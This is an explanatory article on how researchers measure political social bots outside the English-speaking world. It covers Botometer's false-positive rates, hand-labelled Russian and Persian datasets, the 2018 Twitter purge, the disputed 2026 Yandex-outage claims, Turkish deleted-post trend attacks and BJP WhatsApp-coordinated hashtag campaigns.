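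Gallwitz and Kreil's second check avoided this problem because everyone in the sample had posted about vaccines. For a study of American Twitter users, Adam Dunn and colleagues had scored 5.1 million such accounts and classified 197,971 of them (3.9%) as bots, using a threshold of 0.5. Dunn's team shared the list, and Gallwitz and Kreil took every 1,500th account, 132 in all. Eleven of these no longer existed.

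They judged 116 of the remaining 121 to be people or organisations with no sign of automation, including a paediatrician in California, a medical student in Rwanda and the World Association for Medical Law. At least two had only reposted an appeal that contained the word "vaccinations" and sought a blood donor for a sick golden retriever. The other five used some automation, for example to list Dutch research jobs or to repost anything with the hashtag #GreenEnergy, and none of them spread claims against vaccines. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots, bots would make up only 16 of the 132, or 12%.

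Gallwitz and Kreil also describe two other teams that studied the pandemic on Twitter and followed Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's advice to check the accounts themselves.

| Accounts scored | Flagged accounts checked by hand | Judged to be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties, 2019 | 109 | 0 |
| Users posting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| 500 random users in a debate on masks | 29 | 0 |
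| 675 users in a study of attitudes to vaccines | 68 | 1 |

The mask study is especially useful for interpreting results from other countries because the researchers checked a random sample of all accounts, including those Botometer had not flagged. They found no bots, but Botometer's figure was 5.8%. Keller and Klinger's 7.1% is not much higher, so false alarms could account for most of it.

Error rates were even higher in further tests on people whose identities were known. In May 2019, Botometer classified 12% of a list of Nobel laureates as bots, 17.7% of Reuters journalists and 35.9% of the staff of the German news agency dpa. The two groups of journalists do similar work, so the gap between them may reflect language, but it could also arise if dpa's staff used Twitter less. Botometer also classified 60.7% of the bots in the Botwiki catalogue as human.

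### How bot researchers answer

Gallwitz and Kreil call social bot research "fundamentally flawed" and recommend ignoring any claim about how common bots are unless it comes with a list of the accounts. Gallwitz had gone further in an earlier statement to a German commission of inquiry into AI, arguing that false detections completely explain the supposed discoveries of social bots.

Cresci and colleagues, two of whom (Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer) helped develop Botometer, called such conclusions much too broad in a September 2025 reply in *Social Science Computer Review*. They point out that Gallwitz and Kreil tested one detector, Botometer, which scores accounts individually, whereas others look for groups of accounts that act alike. Botometer's errors don't show whether those other methods work. They also don't show that bots do not exist, only that Botometer's counts are not evidence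 for them.

They also object to the choice of test accounts. Teams of staff often run the accounts of public figures, so a detector's errors on those accounts may not match its errors on ordinary users. This is a fair criticism of the tests on members of Congress, Nobel laureates and German members of parliament, but it does not apply to the 109 followers and the 121 accounts in the vaccine study, which Gallwitz and Kreil drew from the detector's output.

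Cresci and colleagues' most serious complaint is that Gallwitz and Kreil changed their labelling criteria within one study without publishing any written rules. They say the pair sometimes ignored suspended accounts and sometimes treated them as human, and counted people who posted through apps as human although the detector's definition of a bot includes partial automation.

People do disagree about what counts as a bot, but a wider definition would not make Botometer's percentages accurate in these two cases. Gallwitz and Kreil's examples from the German followers include the CDU branch, one user who shared Instagram links and the six people with game apps. Counting all eight as bots, which few readers would do, would still leave about 93% of the flagged accounts as errors. In the vaccine sample, Gallwitz and Kreil had already counted the partly automated accounts separately.

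Cresci and colleagues recommend that future studies have several people label each account independently, using published rules and a scale of automation instead of a yes-or-no choice. They and their critics both advise researchers to check part of a detector's output by hand every time, however well known the detector is. Few of the studies in the previous sections met that standard, though Mendoza and colleagues came close with their check of Chilean candidates' followers.

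### Russian speakers label the accounts first

The New York University group began with human judgement because it wanted to study how governments respond to opposition online. Sanovich et al. (2016) describe how, after the protests of 2011 and 2012, the Russian government stopped trying to persuade its critics. It began making its own messages look more popular and cluttering the opposition's channels, which created a large market for paid commentators and bots.

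They counted an account as a bot only if its posts came from a program that automatically copied material from sources such as news feeds, search results or other accounts. People hired to write posts counted as human, as did people who only reposted others by hand. Cyborgs were a separate category.

More than 50 Russian undergraduates spent 15 weeks examining political accounts, according to *NYU Researchers Make Breakthrough in Russian Bot Detection* (2018), an article in NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News. *The Use of Twitter Bots in Russian Political Communication* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2019) describes the students as native speakers studying social sciences at a major Russian university. At least five of them labelled each account. The researchers kept only accounts with an agreement score above 0.77, which left over 1,000 for training.

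An account on which five Russian speakers disagree is probably a hard case, such as a cyborg or a fanatical supporter who reposts all day. Leaving such accounts out gives the detector cleaner examples, but its accuracy on the remaining clear cases will be higher than on the whole population. The 75% agreement among Varol and colleagues' volunteers isn't comparable, because their sample deliberately included doubtful accounts.

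The detector uses more than four dozen characteristics, including the app that sent each post, the regularity of the intervals between posts, the proportion of hashtags, the ratio of followers to accounts followed and whether the profile has a photo. None of them requires an understanding of Russian, so the coders' knowledge of the language affected the detector only through the labels they assigned. A second program does use the text of posts. It sorts the bots by political side using over 30,000 words, word pairs, hashtags and web addresses, and the researchers trained it on almost 2,000 labelled bots.

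The resulting bot shares are among the highest published for any country's political debate. In *Detecting Bots on Russian Political Twitter*, Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues (2017) examined accounts that actively posted about Russian politics between February 2014 and December 2015. On most days, bots wrote more than half of the posts. Washington Square News reported that the figure reached 80% on some days, though its article changed "most days" to "any given day".

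In the 2019 study, which covers 36 million posts from 2014 to 2018, the detector classified more than 450,000 of 1.88 million accounts as bots, about 24%. That figure is a share of accounts and the earlier one a share of posts, so the drop from over 50% to 24% does not mean that bots became rarer. Many of the 450,000 had posted only a few times, and the researchers went on to study the 120,000 most active ones:

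| Political side | Accounts | Posts | Share of posts that were reposts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 55,730 | 5.9 million | 7% |
| Pro-Kremlin | 32,479 | 4.4 million | 66% |
| Pro-opposition | 20,881 | 2.7 million | 73% |
| Pro-Kyiv | 10,993 | 1.9 million | 71% |

Only about 27% of these bots supported the Kremlin. The largest group was neutral and included many bots that automatically posted news headlines, roughly as Chile's meteorological agency does with its weather reports, although spam accounts may also post news to look respectable. Reporting that "Russian bots make up half of the debate" would therefore mislead most readers.

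The evidence of automation is stronger for neutral bots than for political ones. Neutral bots often posted the same text several times, which someone reading their timelines would quickly notice. Most political bots seldom posted identical messages, though one outlying text appeared 10,210 times among the pro-Kremlin bots. Political bots mainly reposted news organisations and prominent users on their own side, such as the opposition leader Alexei Navalny or the pro-Kremlin outlet *Vzglyad*. The researchers' rules count a person who only reposts as human, so the political categories depend on how well the coders, and then the detector, told automatic reposting from enthusiastic reposting by hand.

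Knowing Russian does not remove that difficulty. But the Russian labels have two advantages over those behind Botometer. They come from the population that the researchers wanted to measure, and the definition of a bot was fixed in advance. The researchers' 2019 memo reports the coders' agreement but no error rate for a fresh random sample of the 1.88 million accounts, which would be needed to correct the 24%.

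### When pro-government bots became active

A later study, *Why Botter* (Stukal, Sanovich and colleagues, 2022), examined when bots acted rather than how many there were. It compared how pro-government bots responded to opposition activity on the street and online. The data covered 1,516 of these bots and over a million of their tweets from 2015 to 2018, according to Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail Use of Bots to Quash Russian Opposition, Cheerlead for Putin*. The opposition accounts included those of the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the independent television channel Dozhd, and the politician Boris Nemtsov, who was assassinated in 2015.

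The bots reacted more strongly to online opposition activity than to offline protests. This suggests that their operators wanted to control the online conversation and did not simply switch the bots on whenever people demonstrated.

The researchers compared the same accounts at different times, so their result is less vulnerable to many of the errors that make estimates of the share of bots unreliable. It doesn't matter much if the detector missed thousands of other bots, and they describe their findings as a lower bound on the effect of bots. False positives would do more damage. Loyal supporters of Vladimir Putin who post by hand would also become more active when Khodorkovsky or Dozhd attracted attention, and an analysis of timing can't separate them from software. The number of accounts is under 5% of the number of pro-Kremlin bots in the 2019 memo, so the researchers may have used a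 stricter selection this time, which would reduce the problem.

### A threshold set by hand-labelled Persian accounts

Most research groups cannot train a new detector. For *Opinion manipulation on Farsi Twitter*, researchers kept Botometer but used human labels to decide how to interpret its scores. They drew 1,163 accounts at random. The team labelled 495, and workshop participants they had trained labelled the other 668, with up to three participants judging each account.

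Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was about 0.67, where 1 means that two people rank the accounts identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. The researchers then divided Botometer's scores into ranges, choosing boundaries that made the labels of accounts within each range as similar as possible.

This addresses the complaint that researchers borrow thresholds from studies of American elections. It can't help where Botometer gives bots and ordinary Persian speakers the same scores, because no threshold would separate them. The team also scored only accounts that were still active, so it missed any bots that Twitter had already suspended.

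### People see more bots than there probably are

The accuracy of human labels depends on the people who give them. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments run at Indiana University, where Botometer's makers also work. Participants estimated what share of social media accounts were bots, sorted 20 profiles into bots and people without learning whether they were right, and then answered the same questions again.

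Participants' average estimate of the share of bots on social media was 31.9% before the task and 37.8% afterwards. Yan and colleagues compare this with 5% in Twitter's own report for 2021, 9% to 15% in Varol and colleagues' study and 20% according to Elon Musk. They conclude that people overestimate how common bots are. That is probably correct, but the only scholarly figure in the comparison came from Botometer, and the participants were guessing about social media in general, not just Twitter.

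Participants' initial confidence in their ability to recognise bots explained about 1% of the differences in accuracy, and people who became more confident during the task did slightly worse. Participants rated their ability at 4.8 out of 7 before the task and 4.2 after it. The share who favoured the strictest regulation of bots rose from 27.1% to 38.6%. The study had no control group that answered the questions twice without seeing profiles, so some of these changes could come from repeating the questions.

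Yan and colleagues cite earlier studies that found people are quicker to see bots among their political opponents, but did not test this themselves. Fröhling and colleagues cite the same line of research, and also studies in which users of Russian and Chinese platforms, like English speakers, struggled to tell bots from people.

Labellers' biases carry over to the detector. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that labellers often expect far too many bots and treat digits in a name or a missing photo as proof. Using five labellers per account, as the Russian project did, reduces individual mistakes but does not correct a prejudice that all five share, as students at one university might. The Russian detector relies on posting apps and timing rather than on whether an account expresses pro-Kremlin opinions, which should limit the effect of political prejudice.

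The temptation to see opponents as bots can be strong in wartime. An October 2026 article on the Ukrainian news site Texty, *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), quotes the researcher Renée DiResta on an unproven story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. DiResta thinks the story spread partly because people find it comforting to believe that their political opponents are not real people.

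### Whom the detectors get wrong

Botometer's errors affect the people it misclassifies as well as the statistics. Ng and colleagues studied the ethics of bot detection by reviewing 51 papers that introduced detectors between 2015 and 2024, running a test on multilingual data, and drawing on reports from Reddit users whom platforms had treated as bots. They found that the training data were mostly in English and came mostly from X, often from political events. They also concluded that detectors are more likely to classify members of some demographic groups as bots.

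The review included only papers written in English, so it may have missed detectors that researchers in Japan, Russia or Brazil described in their own languages. That could somewhat exaggerate the dominance of English, but it's unlikely to change the general picture, since the best-known tools and datasets were within its scope.

Ng and colleagues suggest that American and European readers may see copied text as plagiarism or a sign of automation, while people in East Asia may regard copying a message as an efficient way to spread it. If they are right, a hand-checker from one culture could label an ordinary user from another as a bot, even with a perfect translation of the posts. They do not measure how often this happens, and they acknowledge that their own perspective is mainly American. They recommend more varied training data, clear definitions of acceptable automation and an easier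 way for people to appeal when a platform wrongly treats them as bots.

### Can people still recognise bots that use language models?

Most of the checks described above date from before ChatGPT, when a reader could often recognise a bot by its clumsy, repeated or irrelevant text. Fluent speakers had a particular advantage with foreign operations, because they could spot translation mistakes that an English-trained detector would miss. This advantage has shrunk now that language models write fluent posts in all the major languages and can adapt them to a conversation.

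Ferrara (2023) wrote the review *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT* when GPT-4 was the newest model, and already expected detection methods based on wording to struggle. Ferrara cites a 2019 experiment in which even expert readers had difficulty recognising text from GPT-2, a model far weaker than today's. Ferrara recommends combining evidence from networks and behaviour across several platforms, and extending detection to languages with little training data.

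Identical text has probably lost the most value as a sign of a bot, because a campaign can now have a language model write thousands of versions of a sentence it would once have posted unchanged. The timing of posts, the creation dates of accounts and who reposts whom do not depend on the quality of the writing. But a labeller can't see most of this by reading a profile, and Twitter has stopped displaying the app that sent each post, which was among the best predictors in the Russian study.

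Language models also make it harder to label accounts correctly. If a campaign worker has a model write 50 replies and posts them by hand, the text is automated but the posting is not. If a bot is defined as an account that posts automatically, the worker's account is at most a fake account run by a person. A labeller who noticed the model's style and called the account a bot would be wrong, and so would a detector trained on that label.

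Nobody appears to have measured how well native speakers identify AI-run accounts in a non-English political debate. Researchers could do this by creating the accounts themselves, so they know which ones are AI-run. Christian Grimme and colleagues did something similar before ChatGPT. They built partly and fully automated accounts and, according to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, found that Botometer could not classify them precisely. Repeating the experiment with language models in a real election debate would mean deceiving voters, so it would be more defensible to run it with volunteers on a closed copy of a platform.

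## Account purges, outages and mass deletions as evidence

Bot detectors and human labellers judge an account by what outsiders can see. Platform staff can also see private data, such as the IP addresses and devices it uses. When they remove accounts in bulk, anyone who has been recording follower counts can see who loses the most. An attack on a data centre could expose bots, because software running there would stop posting. Campaigns that push a slogan into the trending list can leave traces too, such as hundreds of posts deleted at the same moment or a shared document of ready-made texts.

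### The Twitter purge of July 2018

In July 2018, with almost no warning, Twitter removed millions of accounts from its users' follower counts. Castanho Silva and Proksch (2020), in *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, used the purge to find out which European politicians had the most of these accounts as followers. Politicians could not influence its timing or rules, so it worked as a natural experiment. The purge probably caused any sudden fall in a politician's followers that week.

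The two researchers had been collecting posts in real time from members of national parliaments in all 28 countries then in the European Union. Twitter's data on each post included the author's follower count at that moment, so they could measure only politicians who posted both before and after the purge. Wells, who summarised the study for the American Political Science Association, puts the sample at about 1,900 members who posted at least once between 2 and 9 July and again between 13 and 20 July. For each member, the researchers compared the last count before 9 July with one from after 13 July.

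The average follower count fell 1.2%, from 35,022 to 34,604. Radical-right politicians lost more, especially those who attacked the EU most strongly. Their counts dropped sharply around 11 July, particularly for members with at least 10,000 followers, and those with 50,000 or more lost an average of 5%.

The timing makes other explanations for the drop unlikely. Castanho Silva and Proksch followed the weekly counts until December. A politician whose supporters were losing interest would have lost followers gradually, not all in one week. They also divided the members into three groups by popularity, which matters because spam accounts tend to follow famous people. If fame alone had attracted the removed accounts, popular conservatives and social democrats would have lost about as large a share of their followers as popular radical-right members did.

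Castanho Silva and Proksch (2022) later corrected their description of the statistical model, which used random effects for party and country, not fixed effects as they had written. A fixed effect gives each country its own baseline, so the model compares politicians only with others from the same country. A random effect also lets countries differ, but it assumes that these differences are unrelated to how many radical-right members a country has. If Twitter removed more followers from everybody in countries with large radical-right parties, part of that difference could end up in the estimate for the radical right. The correction did not change the results, because the published replication files already used random effects. Fixed effects for party could not have worked, because each party belongs to one family and the model would have had no differences between families left to estimate.

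The purge does not show who was responsible for the removed followers. A party could have bought them, or an admirer or foreign operator could have done so without the party's knowledge.

Some of the removed accounts may not have been bots. Twitter said at the time that it had locked them after sudden changes in their behaviour, and that real people had opened most of them. An abandoned account that a spammer had taken over would have counted as a removed follower, and so would a real supporter whom Twitter had locked out for posting aggressively and who never came back. If radical-right supporters behaved that way more often than others, they would have disappeared from the counts more often.

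The total share of bots among these politicians' followers could be higher than 5%, because nobody outside Twitter knows what proportion of bots the company caught. If it caught half, the true share was 10%, and if it caught a quarter, the share was 20%. The catch rate could also differ between parties. Suppose two politicians each have 10% bots. One has cheap purchased followers, of which Twitter catches half, and the other has more carefully made bots, of which it catches a tenth. The first loses 5% of their followers and the second loses 1%. Twitter's catch rate is equivalent to a detector's sensitivity, and it is just as hard to check.

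The study is still better evidence than most of the comparisons between countries in earlier sections, because one company applied its rules everywhere at the same time and the researchers did not need a program that could process Finnish or Greek. However, they compared party families across the whole EU and did not rank countries. Twitter's rules may also have worked better in some languages than in others.

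### Did strikes on Yandex silence Russian bots?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Within a day of the third strike, posts on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had stopped posting among supporters of Germany's far-right AfD, Donald Trump and the British party Reform UK. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was among those who spread the theory, as DiResta recounts in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (2026).

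Nobody who spread the claim showed that the bots ran on Yandex's machines, and an outage there could reveal them only if they did. The reasoning was otherwise sensible. If an operator ran thousands of accounts from one building and the building lost power, the accounts would all stop posting at once, and researchers could count them without a bot detector.

The most shared chart came from Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites and publishes internet traffic statistics. It showed that automated traffic from Yandex's network had fallen to 0.4% of its recent peak on 11 October. According to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, published two days later, most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, which collects web pages for its search engine. The crawler stops whenever Yandex goes offline. One version of the chart, with 674,000 views, added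 the Reform UK logo and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the data had nothing to do with Reform UK.

The chart was also unsuitable because, as Holnburger (2026) notes in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an article for the German research centre CeMAS, its figures cover "verified" bots, meaning automated website visitors whose operators Cloudflare has identified. A covert propaganda network would have no reason to identify itself. Cloudflare also can't observe what accounts do on X or Facebook, and can hardly distinguish a social bot from a person. A head of state had now confused web crawlers with fake supporters, a confusion that Gorwa and Guilbeault described in 2018.

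Graphika, an American company that maps online communities, tested the claim on accounts that it already followed. It compared Sunday 11 October with the Sunday before:

| AfD-related communities | 4 October | 11 October | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 | −4.0% |
| Accounts that posted | 1,037 | 1,022 | −1.4% |

Over the previous 11 weeks, the number of Sunday posts had risen or fallen by as much as 38%, so a fall of 4% was ordinary. Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, had shared a different chart, in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then by 56%. The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day. The chart had no platform or source on it, and by Graphika's figures even a real fall of 30% would not have been unusual for these communities.

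Graphika's comparison can rule out a large drop more easily than a small one. If bots on Yandex's servers had written a tenth of the AfD posts, losing them would have been hard to distinguish from normal variation in the number of posts. The number of accounts is more informative. If a hundred of the 1,037 accounts had stopped posting, others would have had to replace nearly all of them within a week for the total to differ by only 15.

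The accounts in the comparison also averaged about 40 posts each in a single day, so they are a very active core, not a typical sample of AfD supporters. The counts would not include an operation that only followed politicians or liked their posts. They also don't show how many of the 1,022 accounts are bots, because a bot on a server in another country would have kept posting.

LetsData, a second monitor, which tracks disinformation, similarly found that Russia-linked networks kept their usual weekly rhythm after the strikes (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*). One network that had earlier spread imitations of the German newspaper Die Welt was now promoting a fake version of the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform. This is better evidence about the operators than the AfD counts, because LetsData watched networks it had already linked to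 Russia.

After the strikes, Graphika saw its clearest declines in Russian-speaking communities, not in Western political ones. Many people in those Russian-speaking communities use Yandex's services, so an outage could have kept ordinary users offline as well as any bots. Much of the support for the claim about Western politics consisted of people's impressions that replies had become friendlier, which DiResta contrasts with measurements.

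Holnburger explains that outsiders can hardly check a claim like this quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the right to apply for platforms' public data and, under certain conditions, internal data. But the procedures are slow and designed for specific research projects, and platforms often refuse requests. Graphika could answer within two days because it had already been recording the accounts for weeks.

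### Which countries X's 2026 removals concerned

On 27 August 2026, X's safety team announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 accounts, which it suspected was run by Chinese operators. The only target X described was the United States, so the count can't be assigned to any non-English-speaking country's politics. DiResta (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* that about 200 of the accounts had posted about American AI and energy policy, including electricity prices and the profits of data-centre companies.

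Zhang (2026) notes in *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* that X did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts were doing. They may have posted in Chinese, advertised products or done nothing. Zhang wrote for the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government, but this point concerns only what X left out of its statement.

Zhang also describes an earlier removal of similar size that did involve a Chinese-speaking public. In August 2019, Twitter identified 936 accounts that originated in China and targeted Hong Kong's protest movement. It also suspended a network of about 200,000 accounts, many of them spam, before most had become very active. A year later it disclosed 23,750 core accounts and roughly 150,000 more meant to amplify them. The reported size of such a network therefore depends heavily on whether the platform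 counts the accounts that write posts or the much larger set of accounts supporting them.

In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, accused the Chinese government of flooding search results with pornography during political unrest so that its citizens could not find news. He estimated that it had a reserve of 5 to 10 million accounts, all registered before X tightened its sign-up rules. At that size, the August network of 200,000 accounts would be 2% to 4% of the reserve. Bots of this kind make information harder to find rather than making a politician look popular. During a protest, a researcher who searched for posts naming a Chinese city would find a high share of bots, but few of them would be arguing for anything.

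X's other large removal of 2026 was also about American politics. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, reports that the company suspended accounts allegedly linked to Iran, China and Russia before the American midterm elections on 3 November. X believes the operations came from those three countries, but neither removal shows how common bots are in Iranian, Chinese or Russian debates.

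A platform's removal count also doesn't measure how common bots are. Dividing 200,000 by the number of X's users would give the share of accounts that X caught in one investigation, which would rise if the company looked harder, even if the number of bots stayed the same. A country whose networks never appear in such announcements may have few bots, or X may not have investigated it.

Outside researchers used to be able to examine removed accounts because Twitter often gave them the posts it had taken down. From 2019 to 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations, covering networks linked to Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Venezuela and Pakistan, among other countries. Twitter's login records might show that a network operated from China, for example, but not always who ran it or whether the government had ordered it. The researchers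 could look for further evidence on other platforms, and what they found did not always support Twitter's description of the network.

They could also check whether anyone had paid attention. Six networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 American midterms, three linked to China and three to Iran, had posted 705,864 times, and about 84% of those posts received no likes. A count of removed accounts can therefore greatly exaggerate an operation's importance, and X's August announcement gave no engagement figures.

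In an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University explain a way to measure reach without a detector or a platform's help. They and their co-authors followed 11 invented stories about Zelensky's supposed extravagance that a Russian campaign spread between 2023 and 2025. Each story contained a word that hardly anyone had used about Zelensky before, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers only needed to count the posts on X that mentioned him and how many of those also contained the word. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of 8% of all posts about Zelensky.

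That 8% is not a bot share, because the campaign usually paid influencers to start a story, and genuine users who believed it then passed it on. The method works only for stories with a distinctive word, so it can't measure an operation that repeats slogans people already use. But it needs only post counts, which are easier to obtain than the posts themselves, and it could be applied in any language.

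### Turkish trends that began with deleted posts

Twitter's list of trending topics favors sudden bursts of posts, so a campaign can reach it without first building an audience. Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues (2019) found in *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* that companies in Turkey were doing this with posts that almost nobody saw. Astroturfing means faking grassroots support.

A seller chose a phrase for a client, and hundreds of accounts posted it at almost the same time, surrounded by random words, then deleted the posts within minutes. The phrase still trended because Twitter updated its list of trends every five minutes without checking whether the posts it had counted still existed. Anyone who clicked on the phrase found an almost empty page, where the client could be the first to post.

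The researchers confirmed this by letting the sellers take over a decoy account, which they signed up for a free-follower scheme that asked for its password. Over the next six months, the account posted 563 times on phrases that were about to trend and quickly deleted the posts. The texts were strings of two to nine Turkish dictionary words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", and almost all began with a lowercase letter. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends*, a 2023 follow-up, found that the accounts usually post within a single minute and suggests that the attacks succeed more often because the texts do not repeat.

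A researcher who downloads posts afterwards will not find the deleted ones. Elmas and colleagues instead used a public archive of 1% of all Twitter posts, which also recorded the exact time of each deletion. They examined 4,255 Turkish trends by hand and found that 838 of them (20%) had received a burst of random-word posts that were then deleted. They then wrote a rule that counted a trend as attacked if the archive contained at least four deleted random-word posts about it, equivalent to about 400 across Twitter, and if more than 45% of all its random-word posts had been deleted. In their test, the rule found 98.9% of the attacked trends and produced no false alarms.

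The rule is far more accurate than any bot detector in the earlier sections because its task is much easier. Hardly any real person posts a random list of dictionary words and deletes it moments later. The rule can't detect any other method of manipulation, including bots that leave their posts online.

Between June 2015 and September 2019, the rule identified 32,895 attacked trends and 108,682 participating accounts. For the summer of 2019, Elmas and colleagues also had the trending list recorded every five minutes. On an average day, attacks accounted for 27% of the phrases that reached Turkey's top ten and 47% of those in its top five. The share for the top five peaked at 68%, four days before the rerun of Istanbul's mayoral election. About 20% of the phrases in the worldwide top ten came from the same attacks.

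In at least 90.6% of cases, there was little or no earlier discussion of the phrase, so the attack created the trend. Attacked phrases typically reached the trending list about five minutes after their first burst, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends.

The accounts were a mixture. Elmas and colleagues examined 1,031 that were still active in March 2019:

| Type of account | Number |
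|---|---|
| Apparently real people with ordinary posts and conversations | 486 |
| Inactive apart from the deleted posts | 304 |
| Accounts that only reposted | 157 |
| Not classified | 84 |

Most accounts in the first group probably belonged to people whose passwords the sellers had obtained. Some had openly posted an opposition candidate's slogan, while their deleted posts included a hashtag declaring love for President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. The researchers contacted 13 owners of such accounts. Some had not known that their accounts were being used this way. Others felt helpless or did not think the problem serious enough to act on, because the posts disappeared so quickly.

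Software wrote the deleted posts, but the owners of these accounts wrote most of the visible ones. An account that its owner uses regularly is not a bot just because a seller uses it for a few minutes a day, so the figure of 108,682 includes many hijacked accounts as well as bots. Botometer would also miss the hijacked accounts, because it examines the posts that remain on a profile.

Most of the trends had little to do with party politics. The researchers sorted all 6,566 attacked phrases from 2019 by subject:

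| Subject | Phrases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, mostly for betting sites | 2,131 | 32% |
| Miscellaneous | 1,730 | 26% |
| Appeals to the government, for example for jobs or pardons | 1,219 | 19% |
| Party politics | 802 | 12% |
| Slogans of religious cults | 592 | 9% |
| Boycotts of companies | 92 | 1% |

Of the 802 political phrases, 472 either supported Erdoğan's party, the AKP, or attacked its opponents, and 118 supported the main opposition party, the CHP. The same groups of accounts often promoted phrases for rival parties, and one group promoted 80 for the CHP and 80 for the AKP. This fits a market in which independent sellers serve whoever pays, so it's impossible to tell from the accounts alone which party ordered a trend, and a party's admirers could have bought it instead.

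These attacks can mislead researchers as well as voters. In September 2018, a hashtag meaning "Syrians get out" reached the Turkish trends through posts that were then deleted, and many real posts followed. Several academic papers treated the hashtag as a spontaneous expression of public feeling. Many of the real posts presumably expressed genuine anger, but the papers did not account for how the hashtag became prominent.

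Twitter acknowledged the problem in July 2019, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021. In June 2020 the company removed 7,340 Turkish accounts, and Elmas and colleagues could identify 77 of them as participants. Only five of the 77 appeared to be pro-government, and eight were openly anti-government. The researchers also looked for the same pattern outside Turkey but found no certain cases. Their rule was built around the habits of a few Turkish sellers and may have missed sellers in other countries who worked differently, so the result does not show that Turkish politics is unusually dishonest.

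### Indian trends organised through WhatsApp

In India, the evidence came from private messaging groups instead of deleted posts. Before the 2019 general election, journalists reported that supporters of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) were using WhatsApp to organize Twitter trends. For *Trend Alert* (2021), Jakesch, Garimella and colleagues joined 664 pro-BJP groups through public invitation links and searched them for messages that contained both a Twitter hashtag and a link to a Google document.

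The researchers found messages for 75 campaigns. Each message gave a hashtag, a date and a time, and the documents held an average of 60 ready-made posts each. Organisers asked participants to change the wording slightly, but many did not. The researchers collected 2.4 million posts by 244,000 users and compared them with the documents, ignoring hashtags, links and punctuation. For longer posts, they allowed up to five characters to differ. They found 82,200 original posts that came from the documents.

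One campaign, for the hashtag #ModiMeinHaiDum (roughly, "Modi is strong"), was due to begin at 9 a.m. on 19 March 2019. By 9:05, 68 people had published almost 500 of the prepared posts. By 9:30 the hashtag had 4,800 posts and was trending across India. It trended for eight hours. By the end of the day it had 46,000 posts, and 416 accounts had used the prepared texts.

Across the 75 campaigns, an average of 141 accounts per campaign copied posts from the documents, and 69 of the hashtags became national trends. Most trended after about 5,000 posts in half an hour, including reposts and posts from people who had simply noticed the hashtag. News organisations such as The Hindu and HuffPost India picked up 32 of the hashtags.

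The messages and the pattern of participation suggest that the participants were people. The messages asked group members to act, thanked them and sometimes pressed them to help, but Jakesch and colleagues found no offers of payment. Most participants joined only one or two campaigns, whereas an operator who had paid for accounts or built bots would normally reuse them, as the Turkish sellers did. The 3% who joined more than five campaigns wrote 21% of the prepared posts.

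The researchers read the profiles of the 50 accounts that had joined more than ten. Sixteen described themselves as members of the BJP's social media department, six were official accounts of leading BJP politicians, and 18 others mentioned a link to the party or to the RSS, a Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation. The remaining ten called themselves committed supporters or patriots. All were openly partisan and most displayed a political affiliation, so they do not fit the definition of human-run fake accounts either.

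The evidence about the occasional participants is less direct, because nobody checked their profiles individually. It seems unlikely that an operator avoided notice by using thousands of bots once each, since the organisers recruited people in hundreds of groups and the posts arrived over many minutes instead of all at once. The organisers did use some automation. One phone number sent 42 of the calls to action, and some administrators posted in different groups within milliseconds of one another.

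The party's involvement is clearer than in Turkey. For 42 of the 75 campaigns, users could also publish the prepared posts through Modi's official app, which had more than 10 million installations. Twitter's rules allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause but prohibited "artificial" amplification. The company had taken no significant action against the participants by August 2020. Jakesch and colleagues regard the volunteers' support as genuine but the campaigns as centrally directed, so it is hard to say which rule applies.

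To estimate how common the practice was, the researchers looked for other hashtags with many identical posts. Hashtags for Indian cities, which nobody was likely to manipulate, almost never had more than 20% repeated posts, while all 75 known campaigns did. Among hashtags with at least 500 posts and at least five known participants, 1,131 exceeded 20% and 624 reached 35%. The number peaked in the months around the general election. Both counts cover only one party's network, and only the groups the researchers happened to find. They also saw similar messages in groups supporting the rival Congress party.

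Estimates of the bot share in these debates could vary widely depending on the method. Probably almost none of the volunteers' accounts were bots. But a detector that relies on timing or repeated text would flag people who post the same sentence at the same minute as automated, and a researcher who trusted it could count a few hundred party supporters as a bot network.

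## Why most bot research covers the United States and English

Most bot research uses English-language accounts, and much of it concerns the United States. This also affects the figures for other countries, because researchers in Tokyo or Madrid often use tools that American teams built. Few researchers have studied any non-English-speaking country's politics as closely as the teams that examined Turkish and Indian trends.

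### How lopsided the research is

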